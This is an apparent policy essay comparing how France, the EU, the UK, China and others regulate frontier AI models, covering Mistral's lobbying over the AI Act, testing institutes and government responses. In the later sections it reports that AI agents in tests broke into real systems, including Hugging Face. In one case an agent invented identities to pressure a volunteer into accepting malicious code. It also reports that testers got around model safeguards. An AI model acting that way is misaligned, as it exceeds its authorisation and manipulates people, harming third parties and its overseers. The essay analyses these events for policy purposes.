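French industrial policy explains how the state supports its leading AI developer, Mistral AI, better than it explains what France wants from EU law. In November 2023 France tried to keep binding duties on AI models out of the AI Act, as one would expect of a government protecting a national champion. But Germany and Italy signed the same proposal, and France has since supported both simpler rules and some new ones.

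### The joint paper of November 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, as large general-purpose models were then usually called. That autumn, negotiators discussed putting the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy then proposed an alternative in a joint paper, which several news organisations obtained. According to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023), the three governments opposed any statutory regulation of foundation models and considered the proposed rules untested.

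France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The Decoder explains that a company could choose whether to sign a code, but would have to follow it if it did. Each developer would publish a "model card" describing its model's abilities and limits. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first, though the governments left open the possibility of adding them later.

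Suppose a developer signed a code and then did not disclose in its model card that the model was good at helping hackers. Under the joint paper, officials could point out the omission but could not fine the company.

France, Germany and Italy argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than models. This works well when a bank uses a model to reject loan applicants, because regulators can hold the bank responsible for its decisions, but it works badly when a criminal downloads a model and runs it at home.

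The three governments opposed an earlier proposal to bind only major developers, most of them American, even though it would have spared Mistral. Their opposition is hard to explain as protection for small European companies. The Decoder reports that they objected because the proposal could reduce trust in smaller European developers. They may also have expected companies from their own countries to become major developers soon.

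### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their lobbyists

Mistral was seven months old at the time. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, had joined its first funding round in June 2023, so the French state already had a financial interest in Mistral when France argued about the rules. Germany's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, announced a funding package of more than $500 million the same month as the joint paper. Both companies had reason to fear fixed compliance costs. Hiring ten more safety staff would make little difference to Google but would be a large expense for Mistral, which had a few dozen employees at most.

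Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, ran its EU relations. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, he played a key role in persuading the French government to oppose regulating foundation models. Large industrial companies wanted lighter rules too. In June 2023, executives from more than 150 companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter against Parliament's version of the Act.

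American companies were lobbying on the same side. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes a push by the largest technology companies against rules for foundation models, with support from major member states. The group later reported that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, but it still concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had made the difference (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Meeting counts measure access to officials, so they cannot show whose arguments persuaded ministers.

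Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. They announced the partnership in February 2024, a few weeks after all 27 EU governments had approved the Act. By protecting Mistral as an independent French champion, the French government had also helped a future partner of Microsoft, one of the American companies it wanted Europe to rely on less.

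### What the three governments got

*Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology, said the joint paper should speed up the negotiations. Those talks ended less than three weeks later, on December 8, but the Act puts binding duties on model developers, which the three governments had most wanted to avoid.

They got something close to several of their other requests, including a voluntary code and a first year without fines. Mistral's models at the time were far below the computing threshold for the strictest duties. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption suited Mistral, which was giving away most of its models, but open-source groups had also campaigned for exemptions.

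Shortly before Parliament's final vote, three watchdogs, including Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), complained that lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted from the rules". That description was fair for smaller models but not for the largest ones. Macron, by contrast, had complained days after the deal that Europe was regulating technology more strictly than its competitors and would end up producing less of it.

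### Public support for Mistral and data centres

Macron announced €109 billion in investment pledges, largely for data centres, at the AI summit he hosted in Paris in February 2025. Most of the money was to come from private and foreign investors, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Post-war planners had invested public money, but Macron's government mainly offered investors sites, quick grid connections and nuclear electricity. At the summit, he also called for simpler European rules that would bring the EU back into line with the rest of the world.

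The French state has continued to support Mistral. It holds an indirect stake in the company, and the armed forces ministry has signed an agreement to use its models. In eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, denies that the company depends on Macron's favour and says that support for AI crosses party lines.

This support gives French officials leverage over Mistral. They could make a contract or an investment conditional on safety tests, as the steering assumption predicts, but no such condition is publicly known. In 2023 they spared Mistral instead of steering it. Either choice fits France's industrial policy tradition, so their choice in 2023 does not confirm that the tradition predicts AI rules.

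### France and the simplification of the Act

In July 2025, Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year pause on the Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. In an open letter reported by Sifted, they warned that complex rules could hold back European champions and the industries that wanted to use AI. The duties for new models still began on schedule in August. By then Mistral had agreed to sign the Code of Practice, so it evidently thought the rules were tolerable.

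That November the French and German governments jointly called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The delay mattered more to banks, hospitals and manufacturers than to a company that builds models. Lawmakers later granted a longer delay in the Digital Omnibus. France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, thought the proposal was generally beneficial. The compromise that governments confirmed in May 2026 dealt with AI literacy, conformity assessment, testing schemes and high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

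France did not always argue for lighter rules in these negotiations. France and Spain secured a ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes, reportedly with support from Germany and Slovakia (Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI…*). Finland had opposed new bans because they could delay the whole package (Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text*, 2026). France also wanted companies to keep the main responsibility for training their staff to understand AI, while Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to move some of it to governments and the Commission (Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*).

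A defender of the national champion explanation could answer that neither position hurt Mistral much. The deepfake ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because the explanation would then fit French support for any rule that mainly affected other companies.

### Soft law at home

France has no binding rules for general-purpose models beyond EU law, only national AI strategies, guidance and its evaluation institute, INESIA. The data protection authority, CNIL, has published recommendations on how to comply with EU privacy law when training models with personal data.

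The government announced INESIA shortly before the Paris summit. It has no separate legal status and is a network of existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory. Its members study risks to national security and develop ways to test models. INESIA cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

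This lack of binding law is weak evidence of French preferences. The AI Act is meant to prevent member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it expressly allows them, and the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. A French government that wanted stricter rules for developers would have to seek them at the EU level.

### Two safety declarations in 2026

Mistral remained suspicious of new regulation in September 2026, when calls to slow down and regulate AI multiplied in the United States. It accused some competitors of using the moment to strengthen their market position (Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026)). This argument suits a company that wants fewer rules, but the worry is plausible for a smaller developer, since a rule that every company can technically meet may still favour those with the largest legal and safety teams.

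Six days later, leaders from more than 20 countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". German chancellor Friedrich Merz and the leaders of Spain, the Netherlands and Ireland signed it. France was not among the signatories at launch, but Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* cautions that not signing is different from opposing the idea.

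In November Macron launched his own declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they list the September call among the efforts they build on. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration was too weak.

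Macron was meanwhile promoting Mistral as one of the world's few developers of frontier models and warning that people could lose control of AI, according to a Ukrainian news story (Бережная, *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки*, 2026). Schwab and colleagues had placed Mistral below the frontier in July. Four days after the Paris Call, EU leaders held their first AI summit, in Dublin. Competitiveness came first on the agenda, and Mensch was one of two outside speakers (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, 2026). At the summit, Macron demanded computing power, capital and customers for European AI companies (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026).

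### Tradition or a domestic developer?

France and Germany both opposed duties on models in 2023, which suggests that having a domestic developer mattered more than a tradition of state direction. German governments have directed industry less openly than French ones, so if that tradition explained France's opposition, Germany should have been less likely to oppose the duties. Under Hall and Soskice's theory, Germany also had a reason to accept them, because its main industries use models rather than build them.

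Neither a tradition of state intervention in industry nor a prominent domestic model developer accounts for the stances of France, Germany and Italy alike. France had both, while Germany had only the developer, Aleph Alpha. Italy had the tradition, since the state owned much of its heavy industry for decades after the war, but in 2023 it had no developer as prominent as Aleph Alpha or France's Mistral.

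Only two of the 27 EU member states, France and Germany, had a prominent developer of large language models, and both signed the joint paper. If the three signatories had been chosen at random, the chance of including both would have been 1 in 117. But the signatories were also the EU's three most populous countries. Large countries are more likely both to have an AI developer and to write joint papers, so this pattern is only some evidence that having a developer led France and Germany to sign.

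A later change in Germany came closer to an experiment. In September 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest language models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI. Two years later Merz signed the call for mandatory testing, while France, whose developer was still competing, did not. This is what one would expect if having a domestic developer makes a government more lenient.

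The comparison is weaker than it looks. Only eight of the 27 EU member states were on the September list, so France's absence was not unusual. Canada signed even though it has its own AI developer, Cohere. Germany had also changed government since 2023, and a series of incidents with AI agents had made leaders in general more worried about safety. The pattern reversed in November, when France signed the Paris Call and Germany did not.

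Other governments with no domestic developer to protect have also sought lighter rules. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in applying the AI Act, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Germany continued to seek relief after Aleph Alpha changed its strategy, but by then it wanted relief for companies that use AI. Having a domestic developer may therefore influence which rules a government resists more than whether it resists rules at all.

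France's position may also reflect Macron's own preferences, which are hard to separate from those of the French state because he has been president throughout Mistral's existence. The 2027 presidential election will make this easier to judge. Candidates to succeed him already disagree about how France should achieve technological sovereignty and what role Europe should play, according to Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026). If the next president keeps the state's stake in Mistral but takes a different position on EU AI rules, industrial policy will look like a poor explanation of France's stance.

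## Does state capacity decide which rules can be enforced?

State capacity affects how well a government can enforce AI rules, but it does not explain which governments have them. Britain has no frontier AI law, even though it has one of the world's leading institutes for testing AI models. California has passed a law without having such an institute. Enforcement also requires skilled testers to have access to the model, and someone to have the legal power to act on what they find.

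### Five bodies compared

The table covers the main public bodies that examine advanced models or would have to under new rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. China's internet regulator, the CAC, relies on technical bodies such as the standards committee TC260 to write its tests. A dash marks a missing figure, which the government may have published elsewhere.

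| Body | Staff | Budget | Access before release | Power to demand information | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | An extra £120 million (October 2026) | Voluntary | None | None |
| US CAISI | – | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Voluntary | None | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | – | No general right, but signatories of the Code of Practice submit a safety report around the time of release | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
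| Japan AI Safety Institute | About 30 (2025) | – | Voluntary | None of its own | None |
| China's CAC | – | – | Yes, for public services | Yes | Yes |

These resources are hard to compare because the EU staff figure includes lawyers and people who promote the use of AI, and only the British budget figure, from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, dates from 2026. The differences in legal power are much clearer.

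AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT, the department then in charge of it. One of its methods is human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. For example, testers might ask two groups of volunteers to plan the same laboratory procedure, one with the model and the other with only a search engine. In their sample, Schwab and colleagues found this method only in AISI's description of its own approach and the EU's Code of Practice. But even skilled testers can lose control of a test. In July 2026 AISI disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

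Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers can examine it without the developer's help. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites CAISI among the sources for an estimate that leading Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best closed American ones by mid-2026. Outsiders can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees or a law compels access.

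The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most extensive powers of the five, but it uses them mostly to check for prohibited content. Its record therefore does not show whether it could recognise a model that could design a virus.

### Testers and enforcers

Schwab and colleagues recorded 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI across their twenty jurisdictions, which exclude the United States and China. Governments created only 31 of these bodies for AI. Of the 113 older bodies, 84 have since received a formal AI mandate, while 29 affect AI only through their existing work. Ministries and sector regulators, such as financial supervisors, make up more than half of the total.

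About 69 of the 144 bodies, or 48 percent, have enforcement powers. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have them, or roughly 13 percent, compared with 58 percent of the older bodies. Even four is a generous count, because one is a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill, and sources disagree about the powers of another, the UAE's new federal authority. The other two are the EU AI Office and Abu Dhabi's AI council.

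Most bodies that can evaluate models therefore cannot act on the results. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. If a government institute without that power discovers that a new model gives usable instructions for attacking a water supply, it can warn the developer and publish a report, but it cannot take the model off sale. The water regulator can fine a water company for poor security, but it has no authority over the developer and may have no staff who could repeat the test.

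The data record each body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or skills, so they can show that the testing institutes lack powers but not whether the older regulators have any testers.

In 2026, Britain's AISI could test Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch but could not stop Anthropic from releasing them. In a June debate in the House of Lords, one member said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). The weaknesses reportedly included ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have fixed some of the problems before releasing them.

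AISI then lost some of its access. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, which had never happened before (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly refused to give AISI their new models, which was Anthropic's second refusal (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had asked the developers to wait until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

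AISI's expertise did not change during those 17 days, but a request from a foreign government was enough to interrupt its work because AISI had no right to access the models. The extra £120 million will pay for more testing but will not give it that right.

### General capacity and the rules

The World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness usually put the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the top quarter of countries, but their rules for developers range from binding duties in the EU to guidance in Japan. State capacity varies too little among these five to explain such large differences. Japan usually has the highest rating of the five and no binding duty, while China, which has a lower rating but is still in the top half of countries, has the most demanding check before a public launch.

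China's rating may understate its capacity to enforce rules on companies, because it reflects opinions about public services and the civil service more than a government's power over companies. That would help explain how China can enforce its check, but not why Japan, which could surely run a similar one, has chosen not to.

State capacity theory predicted that the EU would rely on developers and national authorities for checks and on its member states for recalls, which was only partly right. Developers do test their own models, but a central office supervises them and the Commission can order a recall itself. A government that wants a small specialist body can set one up more easily than the theory implied. The prediction about recalls may still prove right, since the Commission might need national authorities if a developer ignored its order.

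### Is capacity a cause or a result?

Countries differ much more in specialised capacity, meaning the staff, tools and computing power needed to examine models, than in general capacity. But a link between testers and rules could mean either that having testers makes regulation possible or that governments hire testers because they have decided to regulate.

The findings of Schwab and colleagues give only slight evidence that having an evaluation body is linked to writing binding duties for model developers. The EU and South Korea, the only two jurisdictions in the sample that have written such duties, are both among the eleven with an evaluation body. But there would be a 29 percent chance of this even if the two were unrelated. The other nine have an evaluation body but no such duty of their own.

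EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act when the Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024. South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, a month before parliament passed the Framework Act, but lawmakers had already spent years on AI bills, so the institute is very unlikely to have caused the law.

Britain is hard to explain if capacity results from regulation. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. No statute required it, and ministers had no frontier AI bill before Parliament. The government warned in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that advanced AI could threaten international security or concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued at the time that Britain should understand the technology before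 rushing to regulate it.

Sunak reasoned that the institute's findings would eventually lead to good laws, but three years later they had not led to any law for frontier developers. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Regulation did not produce the institute in the first place, so the British case contradicts both the simple account that regulation creates state capacity and the one that capacity leads to regulation.

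Other governments, including those of Canada, Japan and Singapore, have also built capacity first and put off imposing duties. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating models that Schwab and colleagues collected, 23 set up institutes, toolkits or similar arrangements without requiring anyone to run a test. Imitation may be part of the reason, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, often set up with British help.

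Concern about AI risk probably explains these cases better than capacity or regulation does. A worried government can fund testers, write rules or do both. Funding testers is politically easier, because it costs little and developers have less reason to object to it than to rules.

An institute might make a law less likely if ministers can point to it as proof that they are dealing with the risk. Some supporters of the UK's AISI also want to keep it out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. This worry is reasonable, because a company may be more open with a tester that cannot punish it. The campaign group ControlAI instead proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator with power to enforce safety standards.

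The events of September weaken the argument from trust, since AISI's good relations with developers did not protect its access once the White House objected. A legal right to access might not have protected it either, because American companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. AISI could also remain a testing body while a separate regulator demanded access and acted on the results. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) identifies a lack of statutory powers over access to models. A separate regulator would address that gap without making the testers enforcers.

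### What happens after a law passes

A defender of state capacity theory could reply that it was only meant to explain how well governments carry out their laws, not which laws they choose. The evidence for this narrower claim is better. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the AI Act depends on coordination, adequate institutions and finished technical standards, and the EU has had trouble with all three. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late, and many member states were slow to appoint the national authorities that would enforce those duties.

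But general state capacity does not explain those delays well. Germany and Denmark are both coordinated economies with capable governments, yet Denmark passed the necessary law in May 2025, while Germany missed the August 2 deadline for naming its authorities. Germany's early election that February and the change of government that followed probably mattered more.

The duties for frontier models were not delayed in the same way, partly because a single central office enforces them. The AI Office has also bought expertise it lacked. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has a contract to help it assess the risk of losing control of AI. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. The EU legislated despite a shortage of testers, but the shortage may leave officials unable to fully check developers' answers.

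Hiring outside testers solves only part of the problem. Schwab and colleagues report that independent evaluators who rely on voluntary arrangements get inconsistent access to models, and often have days rather than weeks to test them. The AI Act should help a small technical staff do more, because the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and require the developer to give access.

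China also passed its generative AI rules before it had worked out the details of enforcement. TC260 issued its testing guidelines only after the rules had taken effect. The government then left most of the tests to companies, which kept the CAC's work manageable. The CAC's limited resources probably influenced how it checks chatbots, but they did not stop the government from requiring a check.

All this evidence is about delays and the design of rules. Most of the laws are too new to show whether governments with more testers get better compliance. Researchers would need records of inspections and violations to find out.

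California can enforce some rules without its own testers. The attorney general doesn't need to examine a model to prove that its developer failed to publish a safety plan. But proving that a developer's published report understates what the model can do will probably take a whistleblower, internal documents or an independent test.

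## Do other causes explain the rules better?

Economic institutions, state capacity and industrial policy traditions change over decades, but governments have reversed their AI policies within months. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 without any change in how American firms raise money or train workers, so something else must have caused the reversal. Four other causes are plausible: whether a country hosts frontier developers, which party governs, rivalry between the United States and China, and public opinion.

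### What the timing shows

Economic institutions can't fully explain policy reversals, given the timing, but they could still explain lasting differences between countries, such as why developers risk large fines in the EU and receive only guidance in Japan.

One reply is that institutions fix the range of choices and politics selects within it. That is reasonable, but the range has to exclude something. Since 2023, American governments have used compulsory reporting, voluntary testing, an industry accord, state laws and at least one demand that a company suspend access to a model. They have not required a licence to release a model, but the United States already licenses other products, such as new medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration must approve before they are sold. If Congress passed Senator Schiff's bill requiring approval for advanced models, defenders of the reply could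 widen the range to include licensing. To make the reply testable, they would have to name, before Congress votes, an option that the American economy excludes.

Institutions could also shape how governments react to sudden events. After the same bad news, one government might send a legal demand to a company while another invites its managers to a meeting. The event would then explain when each government responded, and institutions would explain how.

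The timing argument also weakens some rival explanations. The United States hosted most frontier developers and competed with China under both Biden and Trump, so neither fact explains the reversal of January 2025. The change of party explains the reversal, but it cannot explain why the Trump administration began to oversee developers in 2026.

### Hosting the developers

A government that hosts frontier developers could lose jobs, tax revenue and military advantages if it burdens them, so it may be lenient. A government without frontier developers has less to lose at home, but it may fear that foreign companies will withhold their best models.

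British ministers have openly given this second reason. On December 6, 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He pointed out that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He also argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

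The fear has some basis, since Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had lost access to new models for 17 days that autumn. But a request from the White House caused the loss, not a British law. A minister who opposed regulation for other reasons might also find lost access the easiest reason to defend in public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted that most of the leading models come from companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, but still suggested that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

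South Korea is harder to explain with Reynolds's argument. It hosts no frontier developer and has a smaller population than Britain, but its law places binding duties on developers. Its small fines give companies little reason to leave. Britain could pass an equally mild law, so fear of losing access does not explain why it has no such law. The EU's fines are much larger, but developers would be reluctant to give up its market.

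Neither the US federal government nor China has a comprehensive binding law on catastrophic risk from AI models, which is consistent with the idea that hosting frontier developers encourages leniency. France and Germany, each home to a prominent developer in 2023, also resisted EU duties on models that year. California is the main exception, because it has more frontier developers than any other American state and was the first state to impose binding rules on them.

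### The party in power

Parties answer to different voters and donors, and a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders at once. The party in power therefore explains sudden reversals better than the other three causes do.

Party also fits the pattern among American states, since Democratic governors signed all three frontier AI laws. About half the states had Democratic governors in 2026, so there is about a one in ten chance that three states picked at random would all have had Democratic governors. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because New York and Illinois drew on California's law. Most states with Democratic governors have passed no such law, so party is at most part of the explanation.

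Party explains enforcement less well. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on August 3, 2026, to preserve its records of a break-in by its AI agents. Alabama's Republican attorney general issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, later that month, and California's Democratic attorney general did the same on September 30. Officials of both parties may behave much more alike when they can use existing consumer protection law against an unpopular company than when they vote on new AI laws.

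The governing party explains less outside the United States. Britain's Labour government promised a frontier AI law but did not introduce one. China has had the same ruling party throughout, so a change of party cannot explain why its rules loosened in 2023 and tightened in 2026.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Suppose a compulsory safety test delays every new American model by three months. Chinese developers gain three months unless China requires the same test. Each government might therefore avoid requiring the test, even if both countries would be safer with it. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing, saying he wanted to protect the American lead.

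But rivalry can also lead to more control. A government that thinks a model could help an enemy attack its power grid has a reason to inspect the model and restrict who can obtain it. The American testing scheme of June 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities, and by October China had introduced export controls on AI. Rivalry may therefore be better at explaining which dangers governments regulate than how strictly they regulate them. It gives governments a clear reason to worry about hacking and stolen technology, but less reason to worry about a model that deceives its own developer.

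Rivalry doesn't explain the timing well. The two countries were already competing when Biden required developers to report their safety tests, when Trump ended that requirement and when Trump set up voluntary testing. Since rivalry is compatible with all three policies, another cause is needed to explain the choice between them.

### Public opinion

Politicians may regulate AI because voters are worried about it. If so, the countries with the most worried voters should have the strictest rules.

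Comparisons between countries give little support to the idea that public worry about AI leads to stricter rules. People in Europe and North America are generally more nervous about AI than people in Asia. That fits the EU's strict law, but neither the United States nor Canada has a national law binding frontier developers.

South Korea is an even clearer exception. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans. South Korea's parliament had passed its binding law a few months earlier, but the law had not yet taken effect, so it probably did little to reduce public concern.

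Someone who worries that AI is moving too fast may still choose a candidate because of taxes or health care. Public opinion should matter more when an accident puts AI at the centre of the news, so the events of 2026 are a useful test.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The models, which included an unreleased one, were trying to solve an internal hacking test (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

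Later that month, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, the tests do not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

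More disclosures followed in September. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal in June and that other OpenAI agents interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways. Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test.

These incidents come close to a natural experiment because governments with very different economies learned about them at nearly the same time. But the incidents did not affect those governments equally. Agents had reached Australian and American government websites, and one set of incidents happened inside a British government institute. Japan and the Gulf states had no domestic case as prominent.

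### Five responses in three months

The American federal response was mostly voluntary. The one-page White House accord of September 29 calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and also mentions possible future laws (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). State officials instead turned to subpoenas and existing law. California's new reporting rule was of little use because officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet its threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*).

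The British government concentrated on its own expertise and defences. By October 12 it had agreed with developers and the US government on continued access to new models, and had begun planning how to respond if AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). It also extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. The programme's pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. Changes to a cybersecurity bill were under consideration, but the government announced no duty on model developers.

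The European Commission relied on the AI Act. A spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to pace the technology.

The incidents exposed two weaknesses in the European rules. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about a May incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission's powers over models still in testing are also disputed. The Commission maintains that a developer's safety duties begin with the model's main training run, but Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher, told Soares that because the Act is product legislation, its application to unreleased models is uncertain.

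In August, China announced that it would speed up work on a broader AI law. It published its third safety framework in September and had introduced export controls by October. Japan's response is less clear because Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting data on July 30, nine days after Axios reported OpenAI's disclosure, so their study describes Japan before the shock.

| Government | Main response by late October 2026 | Legal form | Could it have happened without the incidents? |
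|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Industry accord | Voluntary | Perhaps, since voluntary testing began in June |
| US states | Letters and subpoenas to OpenAI | Existing law | No, they concern the incidents |
| UK | Continued testing, incident planning, possible bill changes | Mostly voluntary | Partly, since testing began in 2023 |
| EU | Requests for information to developers | Binding powers | Probably, since the powers were due in August |
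| China | Third safety framework, export controls | Guidance and security rules | Probably for the framework, unclear for the controls |
| Japan | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Did the form follow national habit?

The responses broadly fit the idea that the shock led governments to act, while national habit shaped the legal form of their action. The White House sought promises, state attorneys general prepared for court, Britain expanded testing and the Commission used a statute. None of these governments replaced its usual method with another country's.

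Three months is too short to test the idea properly, however. The EU took nearly three years to get from a proposal to political agreement on the AI Act, and California passed its law a year after its governor vetoed the previous bill. In the first few months after an accident, almost any government must use the tools it already has. A forecaster who knew nothing about political economy could have predicted the same responses by assuming that every government would do what it had done before. Two or three years would be a harder test, because legislators would have had time to write new laws.

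It is also hard to show that the incidents made governments act more. The Act had set the dates for the EU's enforcement powers long before July. China's framework came out in September, as both earlier versions had. Trump signed the testing order in June, before OpenAI's disclosure. The state subpoenas are the best evidence of a direct effect because they name the incident they concern.

Much of the activity also produced no new duties for developers. Dempsey describes a "regulatory whirlwind" but warns that a lot of it may be churn. In late September, Parekh (2026) judged in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that governments were mostly debating, drafting and waiting. Two months later, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report after an incident. That claim is too broad for the EU, which requires reports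 of serious incidents, but the missing RubyGems report shows that a legal duty does not guarantee disclosure.

Researchers could measure the effect better by repeating Schwab and colleagues' search with the same terms. The original search ended just after the shock began, so it is a good baseline. Researchers would still need to separate new provisions from those already planned, and to add the United States and China.

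### Why the causes are hard to separate

Hosting developers and rivalry are especially hard to tell apart because the two main hosts are also the two main rivals.

| Government | Hosts frontier developers | One of the two main rivals | Binding developer duties on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Mostly guidance |
| EU | No | No | Yes |
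| France | No | No | Yes, through EU law |
| UK | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | No |
| Gulf states | No | No | No |

Suppose a researcher scores the strictness of each government's rules and tries to explain the scores with a simple equation:

y = a + hH + rR

Here y is strictness, H is 1 for a host and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for a main rival and 0 otherwise. The constant a is the average score of a government that is neither, while h and r are the effects of hosting and rivalry. In the table, H and R are the same for every government, so the equation becomes:

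y = a + (h + r)H

The data can then show only the sum of the two effects. If hosts score two points lower on strictness on average, hosting might account for the whole difference, or rivalry might. Hosting might also lower the score by three points while rivalry raises it by one. Measuring strictness more precisely would not separate the two effects.

Adding more causes makes the problem worse. A regression with a constant and six causes that don't overlap completely can fit any set of scores for seven governments exactly, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that those causes were the right ones.

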